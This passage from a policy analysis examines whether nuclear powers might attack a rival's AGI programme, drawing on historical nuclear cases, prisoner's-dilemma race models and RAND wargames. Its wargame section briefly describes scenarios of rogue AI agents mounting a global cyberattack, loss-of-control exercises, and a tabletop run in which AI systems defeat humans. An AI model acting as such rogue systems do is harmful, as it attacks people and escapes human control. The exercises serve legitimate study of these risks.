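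Their most worrying result is that the prospect of military retaliation did not deter attackers. States accepted serious consequences if they felt threatened enough. But the study covers only targets without nuclear weapons, so it can't show whether a leader would risk nuclear retaliation. The statistics also fit poorly with some individual cases. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann describes several governments that held back partly because they feared a wider war or international condemnation.

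Fuhrmann also notes that every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy. In the peacetime cases, the attacker was stronger than its target and, by most accounts, already had nuclear weapons. This pattern looks more like a leading state preventing a rival from catching up than like China attacking the United States because it is falling behind in AI. Burdette and Demelash also considered the former the likelier form of preventive war over AGI.

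#### Iraq 1981 and Syria 2007

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osiraq, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad, and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The reactor was officially civilian and under international safeguards, but Israel did not trust Saddam Hussein's intentions. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said afterwards that without the attack, Iraq would have built several nuclear bombs and Israel would have been lost.

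The raid's effectiveness is still disputed. France, an essential supplier, refused to give Iraq further nuclear help. But Iraq put more effort into a secret programme, and in 1991 American bombers missed some of its facilities because the United States did not know they existed. The Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that an attack can drive a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security.

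Syria was an easier target. Its reactor at al Kibar was not yet running when Israel bombed it in September 2007. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had first asked President George W. Bush to do it. Bush thought the mission would be militarily simple but refused because he expected a political backlash if the United States bombed a country without warning. Syria did not retaliate, and it bulldozed the ruins, apparently to hide them from inspectors.

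The Iraqi and Syrian nuclear programmes each depended on one main facility, and neither was about to produce a weapon when it was attacked. Early attacks have had the best results, but they are the hardest to justify because the danger is still remote. An attack on an AI programme early enough to be effective would also be hard to justify, because it would probably hit a private company that was breaking no law.

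#### Iran

Iran is the closest historical case to the escalation ladder that Delaney describes for AI. Around 2009 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Assassins later killed several Iranian nuclear scientists. Researchers at Georgia Tech report that at least four countries have captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists from nine national nuclear programmes. A 2015 agreement limited Iran's uranium enrichment, but the United States withdrew from it in 2018 and Iran gradually stopped complying.

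On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear and military sites and killed more nuclear scientists. American bombers joined on 22 June and attacked three nuclear sites, including the enrichment plant at Fordow, deep under a mountain. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar before a ceasefire on 24 June. Estimates of how long the attacks had delayed Iran's nuclear programme ranged from a few months to about two years. International inspectors could no longer confirm where Iran kept its most highly enriched uranium.

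The 2025 attack on Iran was a useful test of arguments from past cases. In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps had judged an attack less likely than media coverage often implied, because Israel and Iran had never fought each other directly and Iran's facilities were spread over many sites, some of them possibly secret. By 2025, Israel and Iran had exchanged direct strikes, in April and October 2024, so the most important restraint in the statistical study no longer applied. Iran's facilities were still dispersed, but this did not prevent the attack.

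Sabotage against Iran may have delayed a war, but it did not prevent one. The escalation from sabotage to war took more than 15 years, and the two sides negotiated an agreement during that time. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, so its attackers could bomb it without risking nuclear retaliation against their own cities.

### Attacks that governments considered and rejected

#### The United States and the Soviet Union

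There is much less evidence about attacks on nuclear-armed rivals. The clearest early case is the American debate over attacking the Soviet Union. The Soviets tested their first atomic bomb in August 1949, but for years they could do far less damage to the United States than they would suffer in return. Some American officials and military officers wanted to attack before the United States lost this advantage. In August 1950, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews publicly suggested starting a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the Truman administration disowned his speech.

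The Truman administration considered the idea of attacking the Soviet Union first in NSC-68, its secret strategy review of April 1950. NSC-68 predicted that an atomic attack would badly hurt the Soviet Union without forcing it to surrender, and that Soviet armies could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It also said that many Americans would find a surprise attack morally repugnant.

In 1953, after the Soviet Union had tested a thermonuclear device, President Eisenhower wrote privately that an endless and ruinous arms race might force the United States to consider whether its duty to future generations was to start a war at the best moment. By early 1955 his administration had formally rejected preventive war. American leaders accepted a very large loss of relative power that they could see coming and had the means to attack to prevent. They did not have to choose between war and helplessness,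 because the United States would still be able to retaliate even if the Soviet Union built a large arsenal.

#### American plans against China, 1963–64

President Kennedy considered a Chinese nuclear test likely to be the worst event of the 1960s. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to show that his administration drew up contingency plans for air attacks and discussed commando raids with the Nationalist government on Taiwan. The disarmament chief, William Foster, recalled Kennedy wondering aloud whether an anonymous aeroplane could destroy the Chinese nuclear facilities. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, also recorded the idea of an "accidental drop" on the facilities in his diary account of a White House meeting in June 1963, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *The possibility of an accidental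 drop on Chinese nuclear facilities* (2014).

The administration also wanted Soviet help, but Premier Khrushchev rejected the idea in 1963. The Soviet ambassador rejected it again in September 1964, telling McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against either superpower.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded in 1963 that a Chinese nuclear bomb would not alter the balance of military power in Asia, because China would remain far more vulnerable to the United States than the United States was to China. He thought Chinese leaders would probably use the bomb to deter attacks and gain prestige, and would stay cautious.

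In April 1964 Johnson examined four ways to carry out the attack: an American air raid, a Nationalist air raid, sabotage by agents in China and a parachute drop of Nationalist saboteurs. He judged that bombing would take a great many flights and that the United States had no suitable agents. A team of 100 saboteurs could do serious damage but could not completely destroy a facility. Even a successful attack would delay China by only about four or five years, after which it would probably rebuild underground. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.

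On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided it was better to let China test a nuclear weapon than to make an unprovoked attack alone, and the president agreed the same day. Burr and Richelson think the approaching election probably influenced him, since he was campaigning as the candidate of peace, but they cannot say how much.

American intelligence misjudged China's nuclear programme in 1964. Analysts expected a plutonium bomb and concluded in August that China would not have enough material for one before 1965. They described a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou as behind schedule, but it had been producing weapons material since January. China tested a uranium bomb on 16 October. An American strike based on the analysts' assessment might have given Lanzhou, the most important target, a low priority.

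Robert Johnson's analysis mattered because it made waiting look tolerable. His argument would not reassure a government that expected a rival's superintelligence to neutralize its deterrent, and that government's analysts might use the same methods to recommend an attack.

#### Soviet threats against China, 1969

By 1969 China had nuclear weapons but few means of delivering them. On 2 March Chinese troops fired on a Soviet patrol on a disputed island in the Ussuri River and killed about 50 Soviet soldiers, according to *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001). More fighting followed there on 15 March, and on the Xinjiang border in August.

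Five days after the August clash, a Soviet intelligence officer in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear facilities. Burr writes that the question may have been a real inquiry, an attempt to frighten China, or both. The State Department thought an attack was less likely than not and called the question a curiosity. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, disagreed and wrote that the Soviets would not ask such a thing lightly.

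Chinese leaders took the threat seriously. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023), they left Beijing by October and put China's nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in the country's history. Negotiations reopened the same month, and the crisis ended.

Several things may have held the Soviet Union back. American analysts pointed out that a strike could not permanently remove the Chinese threat. Premier Zhou Enlai had warned that China would answer an attack with a war without boundaries. Soviet leaders may also have got what they wanted when China agreed to talk. It is unclear how much American policy contributed. Nixon secretly raised the readiness of American nuclear forces that October. *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, gives deterring a Soviet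 strike on China as one possible reason. Even America's most senior officers did not know what the alert was for, so Soviet leaders could hardly have been sure what it meant.

Supporters of MAIM could point out that the Soviet threat against China's nuclear programme helped bring China into negotiations. But the threat also led China, a nuclear power, to prepare for war, perhaps in response to a bluff. If Chinese leaders had mistaken a Soviet exercise for the expected attack that October, they would have had their weapons ready and little time to check.

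#### What held the others back

Other governments have come close to attacking a rival's nuclear facilities. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s but called it off at the last minute. Indian officials feared international condemnation, and Pakistan was considering attacks on Indian nuclear sites. Defense Secretary William Perry later said that American leaders were prepared to risk a war during the North Korean crisis of 1994, but a diplomatic agreement ended the crisis for some years.

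States considering an attack also repeatedly asked another power to help or at least approve. The United States asked the Soviet Union about China, and the Soviet Union later asked the United States about China and South Africa. India sought Israeli help against Pakistan. Refusals often made an attack harder or less attractive. The United States and China would have no comparable power to consult about each other's AI. Russia could ask China for help against an American project, and China's answer might matter a great deal.

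### The risks that nuclear powers accept

A government can avoid preventive war and still take great risks with a nuclear-armed rival. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy imposed a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles, while his military advisers prepared for air strikes and an invasion. His aide Theodore Sorensen later reported that Kennedy had put the odds of the Soviets going all the way to war between one in three and even.

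Kennedy's estimate, which Sorensen reported second-hand, was of the odds of war, though people often quote it as the odds of nuclear war. Not every war over Cuba would have destroyed both countries. Even so, the lower figure is well above the 18% chance of ruin that the state in the earlier worked example would accept, and Kennedy took the risk over a much smaller shift in power. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara doubted that the missiles changed the military balance much, and Kennedy was at least as worried about American credibility and appearing weak at home.

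Historians later learned that the danger was worse than Kennedy knew. The Soviet Union had more than 40,000 troops in Cuba, about four times the American estimate, and roughly 100 tactical nuclear warheads that they could have used against an invasion. On 27 October the US Navy dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain considered firing the torpedo and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

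Both leaders were also looking for a way out. Kennedy chose the blockade over an immediate air strike, and he secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. The crisis is strong evidence that leaders will accept a serious chance of nuclear war to prevent a rival's gain, but much weaker evidence that they would start one deliberately. It ended partly because each side could give up something specific. A state with a self-improving AI could not give it up as easily as the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, because copies might remain.

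Nuclear powers have also fought each other directly. The Soviet Union and China clashed in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. Pakistani troops, many posing as militants, had seized mountain positions on the Indian side of the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. India drove many of them out but ordered its air force not to cross the line. American pressure helped persuade Pakistan to withdraw the rest.

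India was less restrained in May 2025. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India struck targets deep inside Pakistan, and both countries used missiles and drones. On 10 May India hit several Pakistani air bases, including one near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear forces. The two countries agreed to a ceasefire the same day.

These conflicts show that nuclear powers sometimes attack each other's territory, and that the fighting can stop well short of nuclear use. A Ukrainian drone attack in June 2025 damaged Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. But none of these attackers was trying to stop a rival from gaining overwhelming power. They fought over borders, over terrorism or in an existing war, where either side could stop without expecting to lose its independence.

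### Do declining powers start major wars?

The political scientist Dale Copeland makes the strongest historical case that states may go to war when a rival is gaining power. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), he argues that the states most likely to start major wars are militarily dominant ones that expect a deep and inevitable decline. They fight, or take risks that could lead to war, because they would be weaker if they waited. Rendall and colleagues cite the book to support their claim that states have historically resorted to preventive war when they feared a rival's decisive advantage.

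Copeland's central example is Germany in 1914. Germany had the best army in Europe, but its leaders expected Russia, with its larger population and growing railway network, to overtake them within a few years. Copeland argues that they deliberately brought about war while they could still win it. He adds that when there are only two great powers, a declining state may attack even if it is no stronger than its rival, because it has no third power to worry about. The United States and China are in a similar position in AI. Copeland also thinks fear of decline led the superpowers to risk an unintended war during the Cold War, as in the Cuban missile crisis.

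A leading objection is that most declining powers do not fight. In *Graceful Decline?* (2011), the political scientists Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent examined 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power declined sharply relative to others. Most responded mainly by cutting commitments and spending. Britain, for example, accepted the rise of the United States without a war. Anyone who studies only major wars will find many frightened, declining states but may miss the many that adapted. Historians also disagree about whether German leaders in 1914 wanted a major war or gambled on a smaller one.

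Copeland's theory partly allows for this, since he expects war only when decline looks deep and unavoidable. Few of the 18 states faced anything as sudden as an intelligence explosion. They could save money by withdrawing from distant places and remain secure at home, but withdrawing would not protect a state that expected its deterrent to fail. The peaceful cases are therefore strong evidence against war over a gradual Chinese or American lead in AI, but only weak evidence against war over a sudden one.

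### What the base rates say

No nuclear power has ever carried out a preventive attack on another's nuclear programme, but this alone does not show that such an attack over AI is very unlikely. The estimate depends heavily on the reference class, the set of past cases treated as comparable. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from few cases, adds one to the number of attacks and two to the number of opportunities, then divides the first total by the second. The table shows the results for three reference classes.

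| Reference class | Opportunities | Attacks | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| States without nuclear weapons that explored building them, and suffered a peacetime strike | About 30 states | 3 (Iraq, Syria, Iran) | 1 in 8 per state |
| Rivalries between nuclear powers (American–Soviet 1949–91, Soviet–Chinese 1964–89, Indian–Pakistani 1998–2026) | 95 years | 0 | 1 in 97 per year |
| Occasions when a nuclear power debated attacking another's nuclear programme (the United States in the 1950s, the Soviet Union in 1969) | 2 | 0 | 1 in 4 per occasion |

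The last two rows use the same history. An attack looks improbable in an average year of rivalry because in most years nobody is considering one. Once leaders are seriously discussing an attack, two cases of restraint are very weak evidence that they will decide against it. The estimate of one in four comes almost entirely from the formula's starting assumption that every rate of attack is equally likely.

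The 1-in-97 figure suits a year in which governments treat AI as an ordinary industry, but it would be misleading if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. None of the figures is a probability of nuclear war, since most attacks in the record led to limited retaliation or none. However, those attacks hit states that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### How far the record transfers to AI

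Some of the restraints that discouraged attacks on nuclear programmes would be stronger for attacks on AI projects. The United States and China have nuclear weapons, while none of the states struck in peacetime did. Their AI industries are also far more dispersed than the Iraqi or Syrian nuclear programmes. An attacker would destroy computers that millions of businesses use, perhaps including businesses in its own country or allied countries. Civilian status alone offers limited protection, though, since Osiraq was a civilian reactor and Iraq repeatedly bombed a power station that Iran was building with West German help.

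American analysts misjudged China's progress towards a bomb even though they could photograph the test tower, and AI progress is even harder to judge from outside. That uncertainty could discourage an attack or provoke one. After a nuclear test, everyone knows it is too late to prevent a new nuclear power. An AI programme may have no equivalent event, so a frightened rival could keep thinking it still had a last chance to act.

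The most important difference is speed, since no past shift in power threatened to make a nuclear deterrent ineffective within months. China tested its first bomb almost ten years after Mao decided to build one, and American officials spent about four of those years discussing what to do. They approached the Soviet Union, learned how little an attack would achieve, and came to see that they could live with a Chinese bomb. American leaders in the 1950s also had years to decide against war with the Soviet Union, and they expected to keep a working deterrent whatever it built.

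If AI progress is gradual, leaders will probably have time for similar second thoughts, and the history of restraint is a reasonable guide. An intelligence explosion would leave them much less time. Robert Johnson needed many months and help from several agencies to show that a Chinese bomb was tolerable and that an attack would achieve little. A government that wants a comparable study of a rival's superintelligence would have to commission it well before the crisis.

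## Games and simulations of a race between the United States and China

No past crisis has involved a rival close to superintelligence, so researchers study imagined ones through formal games and exercises. In a formal game, the modeller lists each side's choices, assumes a payoff to each side for every combination, and works out what each side would do to get its highest payoff. In an exercise, people play leaders in an imaginary crisis while the organisers watch how they reason under pressure.

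Neither games nor simulations measure the probability of a real attack. If players attacked in six exercises out of ten, that would not mean a real attack was 60% likely, because the designers chose the crisis and the players knew that nobody would die. Games are more useful for finding out which beliefs make an attack attractive.

### Sabotage as the best choice for both sides

Root models the race as a game between the United States and China. The simplest version is a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, which two mathematicians devised at RAND in 1950. In the usual story, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they betray each other.

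In Root's version, the two countries get the highest economic growth if both cooperate, yet each does better by sabotaging the other. The payoffs in this table are made up but have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one.

| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
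| **United States sabotages** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 5 by sabotaging it and 4 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 by doing the same and 1 by cooperating. China faces the same choice, so they sabotage each other and get 2 each. This is an equilibrium, meaning neither side could do better by changing only its own choice.

Root then adds "wonder weapons", destabilising weapons that a breakthrough in AGI might make possible, which make competition fiercer. If the only country to commit sabotage would probably get these weapons first, its payoff rises from 5 to 9 and its victim's falls from 1 to −5. Cheating on a cooperative rival now gains a country 5 points instead of 1, and trusting a rival that cheats loses it 7 points instead of 1.

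Repeated play also makes matters worse in Root's analysis. This is surprising, because countries that deal with each other repeatedly can usually punish cheating. A plausible explanation is that an early lead in AI might grow too quickly for the victim to retaliate. The possibility of preemptive strikes adds to the instability, since even a country that would prefer to wait has to worry that its rival won't.

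Root finds that cooperation could return once the model includes risks that accumulate and threaten both countries, such as misuse, proliferation, or AI that does not do what its makers intend. Suppose each country in the table loses 2 points to such risks unless both cooperate. A country that sabotaged a cooperative rival would then get 3 points, less than the 4 it would get by cooperating. With wonder weapons, the loss would have to exceed 5 points to have this effect. Mutual sabotage remains an equilibrium in both cases, so the countries would still need some way to trust each other.

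These results are a problem for the theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to prevent a bid for dominance, but in Root's one-shot game both countries carry out the sabotage. The game also depends on sabotage being worth the effort, and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* gives reasons to doubt that it would be.

### When caution becomes stable

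Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, leave sabotage out and model how fast each country builds. Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. One of them is certain to develop AGI first. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

Here *A* is the payoff to the country that gets AGI first, and *B* is the payoff to the other country, which adopts the technology later. If only one country accelerates, the cautious one comes first with probability *x*, which is below 0.5. The term *c* represents the danger of rushed development, including misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers, which both countries face if either accelerates. The left side of the formula is what a country expects to gain by racing, and the right side is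 the danger it creates for itself.

Suppose that *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3. A country that races alone raises its chance of coming first from 50% to 70%, and coming first is worth 80 more than coming second, so racing gains it 16. If *c* is 10, two cautious countries can expect 60 each. A country that races alone can expect 66 and leaves its rival with 34. If both race, each can expect 50. Racing is the better choice whatever the other country does, although both would prefer to be cautious together.

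If *c* is 25 instead, a country that races against a cautious rival gets 51, less than the 60 it would get by staying cautious too. The race is then a coordination game, in which neither country gains by changing course alone, whether both are cautious or both are racing. If both are racing, a country that slowed down alone would get 19 instead of 35.

The table shows how other assumptions affect the result.

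| Situation | Gain from racing | Shared cost *c* | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 16 | 10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Greater danger from rushed development | 16 | 25 | Coordination game |
| Second country gets 60 instead of 20 | 8 | 10 | Coordination game |
| Racing hardly helps (*x* = 0.45) | 4 | 10 | Coordination game |
| Second country loses 100 | 40 | 25 | Prisoner's dilemma |

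The last row goes beyond the model, in which the second country always gains something from AGI. A government that feared disempowerment would instead expect a large loss, and might race even if it thought racing was very dangerous. The third row suggests that a credible promise to share the benefits of AGI, or to respect the loser's independence, would make second place more tolerable and reduce the pressure to race.

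#### How much trust caution requires

A coordination game is still risky for a country that is not sure what its rival will do. By the model's payoffs, caution is the better choice only if the country thinks the chance that its rival will also be cautious is greater than

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) / *c*.

With a gain from racing of 16 and a shared cost of 25, the required chance is 64%. If the shared cost were 40, it would be 40%. Governments that were more afraid of AGI could therefore cooperate with less trust. Inspections could also help by giving each side better reason to trust the other.

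Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same benefits and dangers, which is doubtful. Suppose that China puts the shared cost at 25 while the United States puts it at 10. The United States would race whatever China did. China would see this and race as well, expecting a payoff of 35 instead of the 60 it could have had if both had been cautious. China would then have good reason to look for a way to slow the United States down, and it might consider sabotage, which the model does not include as an option.

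The model also gives little weight to the kind of war most relevant to this subject, one started to stop AGI from arriving. The cost *c* includes conflict between great powers, but the countries bear that cost only when AGI arrives, and such a war would start earlier. Abraham and colleagues intend the model as a simple common basis for policy discussion and list many ways to extend it, such as giving the countries different payoffs or letting one move first.

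The result could change considerably if the model were extended so that a second racer added danger. In the basic model it adds none, so a country has nothing to lose by joining a race that its rival has started. If a second racer added more than 16 to the danger in the first example, that country would do better to hold back and let its rival win. This is easier to imagine if second place is tolerable than if it means disempowerment.

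### Agreements that weaken as AGI approaches

Governments can change course many times before anyone builds AGI. Abraham and colleagues add a version in which the countries choose again every round, with probability *p* that AGI does not arrive in any given round. Until it arrives, ordinary progress in AI gives each country a payoff per round of *C* if both are cautious, *D* if both race, and *F* if it races alone.

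In one arrangement, both countries agree to be cautious, and if either cheats, both race from then on. Over the whole game, keeping this agreement is worth

0.5(*A* + *B*) + *pC* / (1 − *p*)

to each country. Cheating once and then racing is worth

0.5(*A* + *B*) − *c* + *pD* / (1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*F* − *D*).

A country that cheats gains an early advantage but then faces the shared danger and lower returns of an open race. In the first example, with interim returns of 3 for *C*, 1 for *D* and 5 for *F*, the result depends on how soon the countries expect AGI.

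| Chance that AGI arrives in the current round | Value of keeping the agreement | Value of cheating | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87 | 64.2 | Keep it |
| 50% | 63 | 61 | Keep it |
| 80% | 60.8 | 63.9 | Cheat |

With these numbers, the agreement fails once the chance of AGI in the current round exceeds about 61%, because there may be no later round in which to punish cheating. This happens even though the countries have not become more hostile. A false belief that AGI was close would have the same effect, so confident predictions from AI companies could weaken an agreement that would otherwise have lasted.

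A state must also detect cheating before it can punish it. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* addresses this problem with a separate model. Each state first decides how much to oversee its own AI industry beyond what it needs for domestic reasons. Then, in each round until AGI arrives, it complies with an agreement, races openly or cheats in secret. A government that can't see what its own companies are doing can't prove to a rival that it is complying. Two governments may also leave their industries opaque because each doubts that the other would make its own industry visible.

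In this model, fear of catastrophe deters some secret cheating, since the cheater would suffer too, but it doesn't deter cheating meant purely to get AGI first. Verification helps against that kind of cheating, but becomes less effective as AGI seems to get closer and the time left for punishment runs out. Once that time has run out, only measures that affect a country after AGI arrives might still deter it. RAND recommends developing such measures early, while the threat of ordinary punishment can still back them up.

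This would be difficult because of the power-shift problem that Patell and Guest describe, in which a country with a decisive advantage may not care about penalties. The measures would work much better if AGI gave its owner a large but limited advantage. If the advantage were decisive, inspections and later penalties would no longer help a state that suspected cheating late in the race, and sabotage might look like the only punishment left.

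### What happens when people play the leaders

Formal models leave out confusion, anger and bad advice, but exercises with human players can include some of them. RAND's Breakwater is the game most directly about preventive attack. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) starts from the possibility that the United States or China might attack parts of the other's AI industry to stay ahead or to keep the other from reaching AGI first. The attack could use military force, cyber weapons or other means that go beyond normal peacetime competition.

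RAND built Breakwater to study when competitors would resort to such attacks, how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take, and what makes the rivalry more or less stable. The role of beliefs may be the most useful of these to explore, because Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same view of AGI. In a game with people, one team may become convinced that its rival is months from success while the other thinks it has years. RAND describes its findings from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, which is appropriate for a new game.

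#### Deciding whom to blame

RAND has also run a series of Day After AGI exercises, in which players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the American president in a crisis. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, explain that each scenario is both an immediate crisis and a sign that AI is about to transform the world. RAND's reports on the exercises collect the problems players raise and the preparations they wish the government had made.

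*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a game in which players had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The responses players favoured if China was responsible were incompatible with those they favoured against terrorists or a rogue AI, so they considered it essential to identify the attacker quickly.

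This suggests how an AI accident could become an international crisis. If American officials mistook rogue agents for a Chinese attack, they might retaliate against a country that had done nothing. Chinese officials could make the same mistake about an American system. Many of the players also thought that a real rogue AI might have spread so widely that an effective response would be nearly impossible. A government in that position might be tempted to believe that a foreign state was behind the attack, because it could at least threaten a state.

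Another scenario, from RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, resembles the lower steps of Delaney's escalation ladder. In it, China runs an influence campaign that exploits American anger about job losses and fears about AI safety, then physically attacks AI infrastructure. RAND ran seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026, with former federal officials among the players.

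The players struggled to work out who was responsible soon enough to be useful, because protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack were hard to tell apart. They also found that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber responses might be inadequate. RAND recommends faster attribution, more varied ways to respond and clear plans for escalation.

Slow attribution might delay retaliation, as it can after covert sabotage. But if the evidence against China then emerged all at once, American leaders would have to respond to a whole campaign instead of one small incident.

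Both scenarios put the players in the position of a government already under attack, so they are better evidence about how the United States might respond than about why a country that was falling behind would attack. Much of RAND's other work with these exercises is about a different danger, losing control of AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026. Its scenarios include one about a cyber surprise and another about energy on the Korean Peninsula.

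#### Longer races

Some games simulate years of the race instead of starting in the middle of a crisis. RAND designed one of them, Tsunami, to explore how AGI would affect relations between states while their leaders also cope with economic, military and cultural changes at home. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) presents lessons from the game about how nations might behave.

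In Intelligence Rising, teams represent AI companies as well as governments. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes a typical game as lasting four or five hours, with four teams such as the United States, China, OpenAI and DeepSeek. The organisers tried to make a much shorter version, but Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios that it did not work.

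In 43 of these games, all the players tried to accumulate researchers, data and computing power. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI progress in the games without stopping it, and made the situation less stable. This suggests that a country that sabotaged its rival's chip supply would gain a little time but make the rival more hostile. But the result is weak evidence about real supply chains, because the game's rules and facilitators help determine what a disruption does.

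In one run of the AI Futures tabletop exercise, an alarmed and competent American government led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In another, an alarmed and competent China considered American dominance of AI as unacceptable as a catastrophe caused by AI, but it had much less leverage than the United States, and the AI systems won easily. Two games are weak evidence, but the second illustrates how a country can be determined to stop a race and still lack a good way to do it.

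A game's results also depend on who plays. An American playing a Chinese leader shows how Americans think Chinese leaders would reason, and may repeat the misunderstandings that would cause trouble in a real crisis. Players also know that the game will end in a few hours and that they won't have to live with the result. This could make them more reckless than real leaders, or it could make them calmer because they don't fear for their families or expect to lose power.

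Games in which language models play the leaders are weak evidence of how human leaders would act, because the models' choices reflect their training and instructions rather than fear of death or defeat. The results can also be hard to reproduce. In War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, models playing two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute avoided war both before and after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons, although earlier studies had led the experimenters to expect escalation.

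## Current conduct: what nuclear-armed governments say and do about advanced AI

A government that expected a rival's AI to end its independence would probably act in ways that outsiders could see. It might announce a point in the rival's AI development at which it would attack, send more missile submarines to sea, or offer large concessions in return for a halt. None of the three largest nuclear powers has openly done any of this because of AI. In November 2026 their leaders met in Shenzhen and declared that nobody can win a nuclear war, while their officials argued about computer chips and minerals.

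Public conduct is incomplete evidence. American plans in the 1960s to attack China's nuclear sites stayed secret for decades, and a state sabotaging a rival's laboratories would not announce it. But governments can't easily hide their budgets, their trade policy or what they ask for in negotiations, and these show fairly well what worries them.

### The United States

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Since then, as Rendall and colleagues recount, the idea of a race has taken hold in American politics. President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has praised actions that speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". In March 2026 the White House told Congress to stop state laws from obstructing the "national strategy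 to achieve global AI dominance", according to a document quoted by the historian Niall Ferguson in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026).

A Chinese analyst could use such statements to make a respectable case that the United States wants what Hendrycks and colleagues call a strategic monopoly, but American conduct weakens that case. The government has not set up the project that the commission wanted. Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 with the same comparison to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to speed up scientific research with government data and computers. Private companies still build the most advanced AI, under very little supervision. Ferguson reports that the federal centre responsible for testing it has a budget of $10 million, less than a leading laboratory pays one senior researcher. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking some companies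 to voluntarily submit new models for government review 30 days before release. He had postponed a version in May because he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

The United States still licenses sales to China of the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump's cabinet is divided over such sales. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as in favour of selling American chips to China and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as more hawkish. Trump says he wants to sell only older chips and would accept selling none. A government that thought it was building a decisive weapon would hardly leave the work to lightly supervised companies, and it would hesitate to sell the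 necessary hardware to its main rival. "Dominance" therefore seems, at least for now, to mean something closer to commercial and technological leadership than to the power to disarm China.

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Export controls are the clearest case of one nuclear power openly trying to slow another's AI. The United States is ahead in AI, which fits Burdette and Demelash's view that a leader trying to keep its monopoly may be more dangerous than a rival trying to prevent one. But the controls are peaceful, and China can respond with peaceful measures of its own.

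Trump also says he will penalise companies that build data centres outside the United States. If he does, more of America's AI will be on American soil, so attacking it would mean attacking the homeland. The penalties would also make it even harder to carry out Patell and Guest's escrow idea, under which another country would hold American chips as a guarantee of good behaviour.

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and his administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI. When American officials speak about the risks of SI, they may mean chatbots, hacking tools or any other kind of AI, so their use of the term is not evidence that they expect machines that far exceed humans.

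### China

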